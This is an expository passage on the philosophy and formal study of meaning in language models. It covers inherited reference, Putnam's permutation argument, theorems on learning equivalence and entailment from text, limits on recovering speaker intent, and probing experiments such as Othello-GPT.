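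Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the comparison, though they mention that the philosopher Jessica Pepp also defends derived meaning without intentions. They imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but means something quite different by them. A model trained on that community's writing would be exactly like one trained on ours, so they conclude that the models respond to statistical patterns and not to meaning. The example does show that nothing inside the model depends on which language it was trained on. But the same was true of the libraries of Earth and Twin Earth, and on an externalist view their words still referred to different liquids. A photocopier would also work the same way for both communities, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning.

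Lederman and Mahowald argue that new names pose a harder problem for bibliotechnism. Suppose we ask a model to draw a house out of keyboard characters, make up names for its parts and describe it. The model calls the left window "Orlin" and the chimney "Tesk", and says that Orlin is lower than Tesk. That statement seems to be about the window and the chimney, and anyone can check it against the drawing. But the drawing did not exist until the model made it, so nobody had used these names for its parts before. The names therefore cannot have inherited their reference from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald describe a task of this kind but do not report trying it. They did ask GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and describe him under an invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian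 Reaction, and they take this to be Robespierre.

They consider whether some person's intentions could still give "Orlin" its reference:

- The people who ranked answers in post-training might supply them, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that a model without such training could do the task well enough.
- The developers might have intended the output to refer, as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures, including ones nobody has thought of. But then the same model would produce meaningful names if one team built it as a chatbot, and not if another team built it to measure the probability of sentences.
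- The user might intend the names to refer to parts of the drawing. But if a program that generated random prompts happened to produce this request, "Orlin" would seem to refer just as well.
- The reader might supply the reference by learning something from the text. But a reader could also learn from a frog that croaked something like "rain" only on nights before rain, and the frog's croak would still not be a word.

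Their preferred solution is that the model itself may intend to name the window. They rely on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, applies in many situations and is easy to use. "The apple wants to reach the ground" is a poor explanation because we can predict the apple's motion better from gravity. But if we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and assume that it believes this, we can easily predict that it will say Lu reads French and holds office hours. Predicting the same answers from the model's billions of weights would be infeasible.

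This solution commits Lederman and Mahowald to more than the claim that some new names refer. If models have intentions, then bibliotechnism and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise are both false, and Koch no longer needs design to replace an intention. The solution does not require models to be conscious or especially intelligent, since on many views even fish have beliefs and desires. But someone who thinks that an intention requires consciousness, or a particular kind of internal state, will reject interpretationism and therefore the solution. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for a view with fewer commitments, on which most output has derived meaning but new names such as "Orlin" do not refer.

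There may be another way to defend bibliotechnism, since Kripke allowed that people can introduce a name with a description. If the model writes "I will call the left window of this house Orlin", all the other words in the sentence have histories, and together they pick out the window. A defender could say that the new name gets its reference from the old words. This works less well for "Marion Starlight", because most of the description would also fit Robespierre's ally Saint-Just, and a description can contain mistakes, as Luke's did. To find out whom the model was describing, we would have to ask it further questions, such as where Starlight was born, and see whether the answers consistently fit one man. An interpretationist would say that having someone in mind consists in such a pattern of answers, but others will want to know what is going on inside the model.

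### What a model would gain from inherited reference

The case that language models' words refer to things is strongest for established names and words such as "water" and "beech". People have already connected these words to things, and the objections mostly concern an intention that even young children have only implicitly. Whether a system without any such intention can borrow a word depends on the intention's purpose. Koch argues that it keeps the use of the word continuous, which is plausible but not proven. If a model does borrow the name "Peano", then a chatbot that produces "Peano taught in Bologna" is making a false statement about Peano, not just producing a string that readers treat as one.

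Reference of this kind requires very little. Luke was able to refer to Peano because of a single sentence, and that sentence was wrong. His message would mislead anyone who relied on it, so a text can refer to Peano without conveying any truths about him. Inherited reference also doesn't give a speaker the ability to tell one thing from another. Someone who cannot distinguish elms from beeches can talk about both, but couldn't reliably tell a forester which tree to fell. A text-only model may have read far more about elms than most people have, and this could make it much better informed about them than Luke was about Peano. But that information would come from the content of what it read, not from the history of the word "elm".

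Russell's theory requires understanding to rest on acquaintance, but on Kripke's theory a speaker can refer to something without being acquainted with anything, so Kripke's theory can apply to a text-only model. For the same reason, successfully referring to something is not evidence that the speaker is acquainted with anything. Izzy could write "The kettle is hot" from his chamber, about a particular kettle that someone had described to him on the screen, without ever having felt heat.

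## Mathematical results on what text can and cannot fix

The libraries of Earth and Twin Earth could match letter for letter even though "water" referred to a different liquid on each planet. Mathematical arguments lead to the same conclusion about words for everyday objects, without assuming an exotic chemical. Researchers have also proved that a learner can recover some parts of meaning from text, and that there is a limit to how well any listener can interpret an utterance out of context.

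### Structure and shuffled reference

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell proposed that physics gives us knowledge only of the structure of the world beyond our experience. We know how certain relations arrange things, but not what the things or the relations are in themselves. The English mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that this would be almost no knowledge. Suppose we know only that some relation puts three objects in order. In mathematics a relation is just a set of pairs, so the pairs kettle–cup, cup–spoon and kettle–spoon form a relation that orders a kettle, a cup and a spoon. Any other three objects can be ordered the same way, so we have learned only how many objects there are. Russell admitted in a letter that Newman was right.

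A text seems to do better, because it names a particular relation, such as being heavier, instead of claiming only that some relation exists. Putnam's permutation argument, in *Reason, Truth and History*, casts doubt on this. Suppose that a language has three names and two predicates, along with words such as "and" and "not". The kettle is heavier than the cup, the cup is heavier than the spoon, and the kettle and the cup are hot. We now reinterpret every word by moving from the kettle to the cup, from the cup to the spoon, and from the spoon to the kettle:

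| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the kettle" | kettle | cup |
| "the cup" | cup | spoon |
| "the spoon" | spoon | kettle |
| "is hot" | kettle, cup | cup, spoon |
| "is heavier than" | kettle–cup, cup–spoon, kettle–spoon | cup–spoon, spoon–kettle, cup–kettle |

"The kettle is hot" is still true, because "the kettle" now refers to the cup and "is hot" applies to the cup. "The spoon is hot" is still false. Every other sentence, however long, also keeps its truth value, because the names and predicates have been reinterpreted in matching ways. Someone with a complete list of the truths in this language could not use it to tell which interpretation was correct. Putnam extended the argument to truth conditions by reinterpreting "A cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, without changing whether the sentence is true in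 any possible situation.

More text does not fix what words refer to, since we can reinterpret the new sentences in the same way. Putnam argued that this is true even if we add that "kettle" refers to whatever causes people to say "kettle". He said that this addition is just more theory, and that the word "causes" is as open to reinterpretation as the rest.

The philosopher David Lewis answered in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that some properties are more natural than others, which makes them better candidates for words to refer to. Being heavier is a real difference between objects, and it explains which way a balance tips. The shuffled relation connects the spoon to the kettle only because we put that pair on a list. According to Lewis, the correct interpretation must make most of what we say true and assign natural properties to our words as far as possible. He thought Putnam's reply about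 "more theory" missed the point, because an interpretation has to meet the naturalness requirement, not just make a sentence about it true. This is a good answer to Putnam, but it works only if properties really differ in naturalness, which many philosophers doubt.

If something does tie "is heavier than" to weight, the sentences about weight also determine what the names refer to. There are six ways to assign three names to three objects, and only one of them makes all those sentences true. Two identical cups would still be interchangeable, so how much one fixed relation determines depends on how symmetrical the domain is. Symmetry also matters when researchers try to match a model's arrangement of colour words with the way people see colours.

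Putnam's argument applies to every speaker, so if it showed that a text-only model's words have no definite reference, it would show the same about ours, unless people have something that fixes reference and models lack it. Perception is the obvious candidate. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares a language to a codebook that a community shares. Each word is an index to content that the receiver has acquired through the senses. The paper concludes that text contains the indices and the relations among them but not the content. The permutation argument supports the claim that relations alone do not determine content, but it does not show that only the senses could supply what is missing. Anyone who accepts Lewis's answer, or thinks that words inherit their reference from earlier speakers, will deny that only the senses could do so.

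If two expressions referred to the same object before the shuffle, they still do afterwards, and if one sentence followed from another, it still does. So a learner could know all about sameness of reference and entailment without knowing what any word refers to. The positive theorems are about these two parts of meaning.

### Learning from assertions

A unit test in published code states that two expressions, such as "2+6" and "8", have the same value. Similarly, the English sentence "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" states that two expressions refer to the same thing. Since people usually try to write what is true, a text with many such assertions contains evidence about which expressions have the same value. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a learner could get from this evidence. They wanted to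 turn the dispute over Bender and Koller's octopus into a question with a provable answer.

To be generous to the learner, they let it put questions to an oracle that is always right. For any two expressions e and e′ in a context κ, which is the text on either side of them, the oracle gives

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

where ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in that context. The learner may ask any finite number of questions before it produces a representation of an expression. A second program, which cannot consult the oracle, then receives two of these representations and a context, and has to decide whether the expressions have the same value there. If one learner and one such program succeed for every language in a class, Merrill and colleagues say that they *emulate* the class.

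A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Simple arithmetic is like this, since "2+6" has the value 8 whatever stands next to it. Merrill and colleagues proved that a learner can emulate all such languages. The learner goes through possible strings in a fixed order, uses the oracle to check whether each has the same value as the target expression, and stops at the first that does. If the list begins with the digits 0 to 9, it stops at "8", the ninth string, for both "2+6" and "5+3". It therefore represents both by the number nine, and the second program only has to check whether the two numbers are equal.

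This learner gets no information about the number eight itself, because if we shuffled the values of all the expressions, as Putnam shuffled the kettle and the cup, the oracle's answers and the learner's representations would stay the same. The theorem therefore covers whether two expressions have the same value but doesn't settle what they refer to. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is a relation to objects in the world, a system without direct access to the world lacks meaning.

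Most languages are not strongly transparent. In Python, the value of x depends on an earlier line such as "x = 2", and in English the reference of "it" depends on what came before. Merrill and colleagues constructed a class of languages of this kind that no learner can emulate. Each language contains a constant M, which may be any whole number or infinity, and the learner is not told its value. The programs check whether some number n is less than M. Suppose the learner asks whether the result has the same value as "True" when n is 1, 10 and 1,000, and each time the answer is yes. These answers fit both M = 1,001 and an infinite M, so the learner has to form the same representation in both cases, even though the correct answers differ at n = 2,000. Asking about larger numbers doesn't help, because M could be a whole number larger than any the learner has tried.

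The proof is valid, but it depends on there being infinitely many possibilities and only finitely many questions. A person who could only ask such questions would fail as well. If n cannot exceed a million, a learner can find what it needs in about twenty questions by halving the range each time. Real text also contains more than statements of equality, and a programmer might write in the documentation that M is infinite. Merrill and colleagues do not claim to have proved anything about natural languages, though they expect them to be harder than code. Their standard also allows no mistakes, and an older result suggests caution about requiring that. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that a learner who sees only grammatical sentences cannot in general be sure of identifying the grammar exactly, but language models have learned a great deal of grammar by estimating probabilities instead.

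In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), Wu, Merrill and colleagues tested the theory on trained networks. They invented a language of logical formulas built from T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not". They trained a small model with GPT-2's architecture on equations between formulas with the same value, such as "(T and F) = (F or F)". The training text never stated the value of any formula outright. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a feature off a model's activations, to judge whether two new formulas were equivalent. It was right 98.8 per cent of the time, while a probe on an untrained network did no better than guessing. When they changed the language so that the surrounding formula could invert the value of a symbol, accuracy fell to 79.9 per cent.

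So in practice, a model can learn from text which expressions have the same value, though dependence on context makes this harder. The probe performed at chance unless the training text included equations of each formula with itself, presumably because the model could not otherwise learn what "=" meant. Wu and colleagues also looked at belief reports in English, where two names for the same thing, such as Frege's names for Venus, are not interchangeable. The largest versions of GPT-2 and BERT showed no sign of representing this, but both models date from 2019 or earlier.

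### Reading entailment from probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. "The kettle is boiling" entails "The kettle is hot", but not the other way round. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, argued that entailment affects how often one sentence follows another, and so could be extracted from an ideal language model, one that assigns every text exactly the probability with which people produce it.

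Their simplest case has speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe, or stop. Suppose that a kettle is boiling, merely hot, or cold, each with probability 1/3, and that there are only three sentences to choose from:

| State of the kettle | Speaker's options | "boiling", then "hot" | "boiling" twice | "hot", then "boiling" | "hot" twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boiling | "boiling", "hot", stop | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
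| hot, not boiling | "hot", stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| cold | "cold", stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| average | | 1/27 | 1/27 | 1/27 | 13/108 |

After saying "The kettle is boiling", these speakers are exactly as likely to add that it is hot as to repeat themselves. The two are equally likely whenever the first sentence entails the second. But a speaker who has said that the kettle is hot is more likely to repeat that than to add that it is boiling.

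Real speakers do not choose at random. The British philosopher Paul Grice held that people try to be informative without saying more than they need to. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore considered speakers for whom the probability of saying y after x is proportional to

exp(α I(y | x; w) − c(y))

Here w is the world as the speaker believes it to be, I is the information that y adds for a listener who has already heard x, α is the weight the speaker gives to information, and c is the cost of saying y, for example its length. If x entails y, then y adds nothing, and I is zero. They proved that for such speakers x entails y if and only if

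p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. The left side compares the probability of saying y after x with the probability of stopping there. The right side makes the same comparison after y itself. If both sides are equal, saying y after x is as pointless as saying y twice. Dividing by the probability of stopping takes care of the cost. If "The kettle is hot" costs two units more than stopping, both sides come to e⁻², or about 0.14.

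An erratum weakened the result, because the equation can also come close to holding for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other. The test is also hard to apply in practice. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimated that applying it to four-word sentences by counting alone would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3. Ten-word sentences would take ten million times as much. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but people hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row, so training does little to make its estimate of p(yy) accurate.

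They also proved, more generally, that any relation between sentence meanings can be recovered from an ideal model's probabilities, provided that every difference in that relation affects the probability of some text. The theorem assumes very little about speakers, but its proof gives no method for recovering the relation, and there may be no computable one. The theorem also treats two interpretations as the same if they agree on that relation. For example, if we systematically exchanged the three states of the kettle, every entailment would still hold, so perfect knowledge of entailment would not tell anyone what boiling is.

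Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the equation to real models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Their score was the logarithm of the left side minus the logarithm of the right side. In theory, it should be about zero for entailment and higher otherwise. On four large collections of sentence pairs labelled by people, the score distinguished entailment from non-entailment better than chance, but entailed sentences had higher scores, not lower ones. The models gave them higher probabilities than the theory predicts.

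The reversed test worked better for models that were better at predicting text, and it improved during training. But on specially built examples involving "and" and "or", the original direction was correct, and the same was mostly true for numbers. The reversed direction was correct for "all" and "some" and for passive sentences.

The likely reason for the reversal is that people are more redundant than Grice's principle suggests. Merrill and colleagues took samples from six kinds of writing and looked for sentences that followed from the five sentences before them. They calculated that speakers who always avoid redundancy would produce such sentences at most about 0.001 per cent of the time, but the rate was 0.24 per cent in Wikipedia and 1.88 per cent in a collection of news articles. Many of these sentences were repetitions for emphasis. Others were conclusions, as when a restaurant reviewer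 wrote that the oysters were watery and lacked substance, then added that they were disappointing. Merrill and colleagues showed that the reversal could arise if an explanation makes the conclusion easier to take in, so that both are worth stating. They admit that this does not explain why the direction varies from one construction to another, and that errors in the models' probabilities could also be responsible.

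These results are good evidence that the probabilities contain information correlated with entailment, but weaker evidence that the models represent entailment itself. A sentence that follows from another is usually about the same subject, which could also make it more likely to come next. The changing direction is a more serious problem for the original idea, which was that someone could use the equation to discover entailments from probabilities alone. If its direction depends on the construction, they first need labelled examples to know which way to read it.

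### A ceiling on recovering what a speaker meant

Bender and Koller defined understanding as recovering what a speaker intends, which neither sameness of value nor entailment captures. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, proved a limit on exactly this. They describe communication with five variables:

- M is the meaning that the speaker intends.
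- C is the context, which is everything the speaker and listener share apart from the current utterance. It includes who they are, what they can see, and the earlier conversation.
- U is the utterance.
- Z is a representation computed from the utterance alone, such as a language model's activations.
- M̂ is the meaning that a decoder guesses from Z.

They measure uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, such as the two sides of a coin. H(M | U) is the average uncertainty about the meaning that remains once we know the utterance, and it divides into two parts:

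H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains for someone who knows the context, and I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that the context removes. Suppose people say "The kettle is hot" equally often as a warning and as an offer of tea. The sentence alone then leaves one bit of uncertainty. Someone in the room can see whether a child is reaching for the kettle or guests are holding out their cups, so H(M | U, C) is zero and I(M; C | U) is one bit. Cheng and Cotterell assume that people in a conversation normally understand each other, which makes H(M | U, C) small.

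To turn uncertainty into a limit on accuracy, they use Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let p be the probability that the decoder guesses correctly and |M| the number of possible meanings. Then

H(M | U) ≤ H₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(|M| − 1)

where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Given the decoder's guess, we can describe what we still don't know about the meaning in two steps. We don't know whether the guess is correct, which is worth H₂(p) bits. If it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, we also don't know which of the other |M| − 1 meanings is right, and that is worth at most log₂(|M| − 1) bits. Rearranging the inequality gives Cheng and Cotterell's ceiling:

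p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(|M| − 1)

Suppose there are ten meanings and one bit of uncertainty left. Since p is on both sides of the inequality, we find the largest value that satisfies it by trial. With p = 0.865, H₂(p) is about 0.571, and (1 − p) log₂ 9 is 0.135 × 3.17, or about 0.428. Their sum is 0.999, almost exactly the one bit required. Any higher p would make the sum too small, so no decoder can be right more than about 86.5 per cent of the time.

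The true limit may be much lower. A decoder can reach 0.865 only if one meaning is much more likely than the other nine, which are all equally likely. If each utterance leaves two equally likely meanings, as in the kettle example, the remaining uncertainty is still one bit, but the best possible accuracy is only 0.5.

The ceiling applies however the representation Z was produced, because Z is computed from the utterance U and so cannot contain more information about M than U does. More training text or human feedback might produce a better representation of the utterance, but neither can add information about M to the utterance itself.

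### Dropped pronouns and colour names

Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the listener can work out who is meant. Instead of "Do you have chewing gum?", a speaker may say the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?" Cheng and Cotterell used a collection of 904,996 short utterances from television subtitles, each with one pronoun, which was missing in 20.3 per cent of them. They gave six models a random sample of 50,000 of these utterances, without the rest of the programme, and trained small networks to predict from the models' activations which of twelve pronouns was correct.

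A simple baseline, which copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I", was right 85 per cent of the time. Cheng and Cotterell put the ceiling at 0.93 in a figure and 0.94 in the text. All six models scored below this ceiling and did little better than the baseline. Three of them had also been trained on images, but unsurprisingly this did not help much, since the test included no pictures.

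The ceiling of 0.93 is less certain. Cheng and Cotterell count 13 possible forms of the utterance, one for each pronoun and one for a missing pronoun, which suggests that they calculated the ceiling from these forms rather than from whole sentences. But the rest of a sentence also contains clues. For example, a question about chewing gum is more likely to be about "you" than about "I". A model that used such clues well could in principle beat a ceiling that ignores them, so the result shows that these models used few clues but doesn't show that the sentences contained few.

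To study meanings that vary continuously, Cheng and Cotterell used a game in which two people see the same three colour chips. One describes a chip, for example as "Darkish red", and the other has to click on it. Using 38,975 successful rounds, they trained networks to estimate the chip's colour from a model's activations for the description alone. They placed the colours in a space where distance roughly matches perceived difference and scaled each of its three dimensions to run from 0 to 1. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 0.2 of the true colour. All the models fell below the ceiling of 0.70.

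This ceiling has weaker support than the one for separate meanings. To apply Fano's inequality, Cheng and Cotterell choose reference points at least twice the tolerance apart and assign each colour to the nearest one. They then reason that an estimate within the tolerance must have the same nearest reference point as the true colour, but this can fail for colours near a boundary. For example, on a line from 0 to 2 with reference points at 0, 1 and 2 and a tolerance of 0.5, the true value might be 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability. A listener who always guesses 0.5 would then succeed every time. Yet the nearest reference point is 0 in one case and 1 in the other, and Cheng and Cotterell's method would put the ceiling at about 0.77. The figure of 0.70 also depends on a classifier that they trained to estimate the remaining uncertainty, and a better classifier might have given a lower estimate.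 The colour test is therefore consistent with a limit near 0.70 but does not establish one.

### What the ceiling leaves open

A person can know a language and still fail to recover what somebody meant on one occasion. A fluent Mandarin speaker who found "Have chewing gum?" on a scrap of paper could not be sure who was meant either. The ceiling for separate meanings applies to that speaker as much as to a language model, yet nobody would conclude that the speaker had not learned Mandarin. Cheng and Cotterell's argument that a system cannot learn what it cannot represent holds for the intention behind a particular utterance, but it does not rule out learning which intentions an expression can serve, or which contexts go with which intentions.

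The theorem also concerns single utterances, whereas language models read long passages. By Cheng and Cotterell's definition, the earlier conversation is part of the context, so a model that reads it has some of what their decoders lacked. We can divide the context into the surrounding text, T, and everything else, R. The rules for entropy then give

H(M | U, T) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; R | U, T)

and only this smaller amount limits a model that reads the surrounding text. Take the example with ten meanings again. If the text before an utterance cleared up 0.8 of the one bit, the ceiling would rise from 0.865 to about 0.98. A novel that mentions the child reaching for the kettle just before the father speaks may clear up everything. A subtitle file gives less help, because the viewers can see the child. How much of the context is missing from text as a whole is an open empirical question.

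The models tested had between 2 billion and 14 billion parameters, and Cheng and Cotterell expect that larger models might come closer to the ceiling. But no model of any size could exceed a correctly calculated ceiling without information from outside the utterance.

A high score would not have settled much about reference either. The networks learned from activations already labeled with the correct pronoun. They could have reached the same accuracy if the labels "I" and "you" had been swapped throughout, just as shuffling the kettle, the cup and the spoon left every sentence's truth value unchanged. Such a test also measures only whether the activations contain the information, which the model might never use when it produces text. Cheng and Cotterell acknowledge that finding out whether it does requires causal evidence, which researchers can get by changing the activations and seeing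 whether the output changes.

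## Experiments on what models represent internally

Engineers often call a language model's activations representations if they correlate with something in the input, but philosophers usually require more. According to Millière and Buckner, theories that explain representation by natural causes have converged on two main conditions. An internal state must carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information. The state must also be capable of being wrong, as a sentence can be. Researchers can test the first two conditions by experiment, but whether a state can be wrong depends on what it is for, which they can't determine from measurements alone.

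### Reading activations and changing them

Millière and Buckner use grammatical number as their example. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" has somehow taken account of the plural subject. To find out whether an activation carries information about the subject's number, researchers run the model on many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural and record the activations at one layer. They then train a probe to tell the two groups apart and test it on new sentences.

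Imagine an activation with only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, instead of thousands. Suppose that the best probe gives the probability of a plural subject as σ(x₁ − x₂), where σ is the function from the reward model's loss, which here turns a score into a probability. For "The keys to the cabinet", the probe and two possible changes to the activation might look like this:

| Activation | x₁ − x₂ | Probability of a plural subject |
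|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), as recorded | 2 | 0.88 |
| (2, 2), number erased | 0 | 0.50 |
| (1, 3), number reversed | −2 | 0.12 |

Probe results can be misleading because a probe that is too powerful may compute the answer from other information in the activation. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare the results with those from an untrained network. Even when a simple probe is accurate, the model may not use the information that the probe detects.

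Testing whether the model uses this information therefore requires changing the activation itself. In the toy example, both changes keep the sum x₁ + x₂ at 4, so they don't affect any other information stored in the sum. If reversing the grammatical number makes the model write "is" instead of "are", the model was relying on that information. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment by Lasri and colleagues (2022), who erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations and found that the model became worse at making verbs agree.

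Showing that a state can misrepresent something takes a different kind of argument. Suppose a state in a frog's brain occurs when a fly passes, and sometimes when a bee does. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee", and the frog never makes a mistake. To say the frog mistook the bee for a fly, we need a reason to think the state is for detecting flies. On many theories, the reason lies in the state's history. Frogs have it because detecting flies fed their ancestors. For a language model, the corresponding history would be its training.

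Once a theory supplies a standard of correctness, researchers can investigate mistakes. If a model writes "The key to the cabinets are", they can check whether the probe classifies the subject as plural. If it does, and pushing the activation towards the singular makes the model write "is", the mistake probably came from an internal state that misrepresented the subject as plural, not from a later step. But grammatical number is a feature of language, so a text-only model could represent it without representing anything outside language.

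### A board game learned from lists of moves

In the best-known search for internal representations of something beyond the symbols, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a very small transformer on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, but a list of moves gives only the squares where the players put their discs.

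The model, Othello-GPT, had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill. Nobody gave it the rules or any information about a board. Li and colleagues trained one version on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. They then checked how often the move each model rated most probable was illegal, using games the models had not seen. The error rate was 0.01 per cent for the version trained on random games, 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained another version without any of the games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

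Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations. The last row of the table comes from a later study, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023).

| Network | Probe | Categories | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained | linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% |
| untrained | two-layer | black, white, empty | 25.4% |
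| trained | two-layer | black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| trained | linear | mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

A linear probe only adds up the activations with fixed weights, as the toy probe did. A two-layer probe can also use nonlinear combinations of them, so it might have computed the board by itself. This is unlikely, because the same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network.

Nanda and colleagues explained why the simpler probe had failed. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players in turn, and its activations encode each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent). To recover a disc's colour, a probe has to combine this with whose turn it is, because a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. A weighted sum of the activations cannot express that combination, but it was enough to classify discs as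 "mine" or "yours".

Both teams also changed the model's activations. Li and colleagues adjusted them in small steps until the probe read one disc as having the other colour. Nanda and colleagues added a vector that pointed towards "mine", "yours" or "empty". They then compared the model's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every move wrongly included or left out. Over 1,000 test positions, errors averaged 2.72 with no intervention, 0.12 with the gradual method and 0.10 with the added vector. When they used a vector to remove a disc, average errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. According to Nanda and colleagues, the earlier interventions worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. This is strong evidence that the model uses the information the probes find.

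Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The models learned the layout of the board as well as the game, with up to 99 per cent accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, and the board features were very similar across models. The first finding is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one small network. But the larger models were also trained on Othello moves, so the study doesn't show what such models learn about the world from ordinary text.

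How Othello-GPT works out the board is less clear. A person would start with the opening position and update it after every move. A transformer has no loop for doing this. Nanda and colleagues point out that it would need about one layer for each move, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe succeeds even on a version with a single layer. Nanda and colleagues also found that from about the middle of the game, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut that doesn't use the complete board may be enough. Yet interventions on the board representation worked in these late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, which suggests that the model has more than one method.

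Millière and Buckner report a 2024 analysis which concluded that the model had learned what they call a "bag of heuristics". It combines many local rules, some of which conflict, into a prediction that is usually right, rather than following one compact procedure. One such rule might be that if someone has just played at one end of a row and the next two squares are full, the discs on those squares have probably changed colour.

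The intervention results still stand, because this finding concerns how the model produces its record of the board, and the interventions show that later steps depend on that record. People also reach correct beliefs by rules of thumb. But a collection of local rules gives less reason to expect success in unusual positions, where the rules may fail together. It also fits less well with the idea of an internal board that the model updates as a whole.

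### Why a game is easier than the world

The state of an Othello board depends entirely on the moves so far, and Li and colleagues note that it is straightforward to write a program that computes the board from the moves. The training games therefore contained everything the model needed, without errors or gaps. By contrast, ordinary text about a kitchen leaves out most facts about it, and some of what the text mentions is false. Li and colleagues also trained their model directly on legal moves, which depend only on the board and whose turn it is, whereas the next word of a text about a kettle depends partly on the kettle but also on the writer's purpose, style and mood.

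The notation for a game is also unusually close to the game itself. When people play Othello by post, writing down a legal move is the same act as making it, whereas writing that a kettle is hot only describes the kettle. Even so, a learner can't tell from the moves that the game uses discs, because players who put cups and saucers on a tiled floor could produce the same lists. This is a small-scale version of the permutation problem.

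The model's board also lacks much of what makes a board matter to a player. Someone who wants to win sees a corner square as a prize, because the opponent can never recapture it. The version trained on random games learned which moves are legal, but nothing in its training favored one legal move over another. Millière and Buckner find no evidence that it internally simulates future moves to plan a victory. So even a complete record of the board is not disclosure, in which squares show up as threats and opportunities.

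### Selection for tracking the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (circulated in 2023, final version published in 2026), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière propose that an internal state is about something in the world, independently of anyone's interpretation, if it meets two conditions. The state must have an appropriate causal and informational relation to the thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The final version's abstract traces these conditions to teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain content by function. For example, some neurons in the visual system respond to edges, and evolution kept them because this helped animals to see. If one of these neurons fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents.

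Text can supply the causal relation indirectly, through a chain of speakers like the one Kripke described for names. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as another link in such a chain, much like the many people who know of enriched uranium only by hearsay.

Selection is harder to find. As Millière and Buckner report, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2021) doubted that next-token prediction could give a model's states any function beyond text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people go on writing "Warsaw". If a model's task is to name the capital, the answer "Warsaw" is now wrong, but it is still right if the task is to predict what people write, which is the model's only task in pretraining.

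Coelho Mollo and Millière mainly reply that modern chatbots also go through post-training. When people rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, an internal state that tracks the facts tends to improve the rankings, and training tends to preserve it for that reason. Williams agrees that this kind of training can give a model tasks that depend on the world. The argument works to the extent that the raters know or check the facts. If they reward whatever sounds right to them, training selects for agreement with their opinions, and the model's states may have the function of tracking those opinions instead.

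Schüle claims that post-training steers a model's output but leaves its internal representations largely unchanged. This raises another worry, that if prediction alone produced these states, human feedback comes too late to give them a function. But evolution often keeps an old feature for a new reason. Feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly, and they now have the function of helping birds fly because flight is part of why birds kept them. Human feedback could likewise give existing states a function if it favours some of them over others. Whether it does so depends on the particular model, and nobody can establish it from the training method alone.

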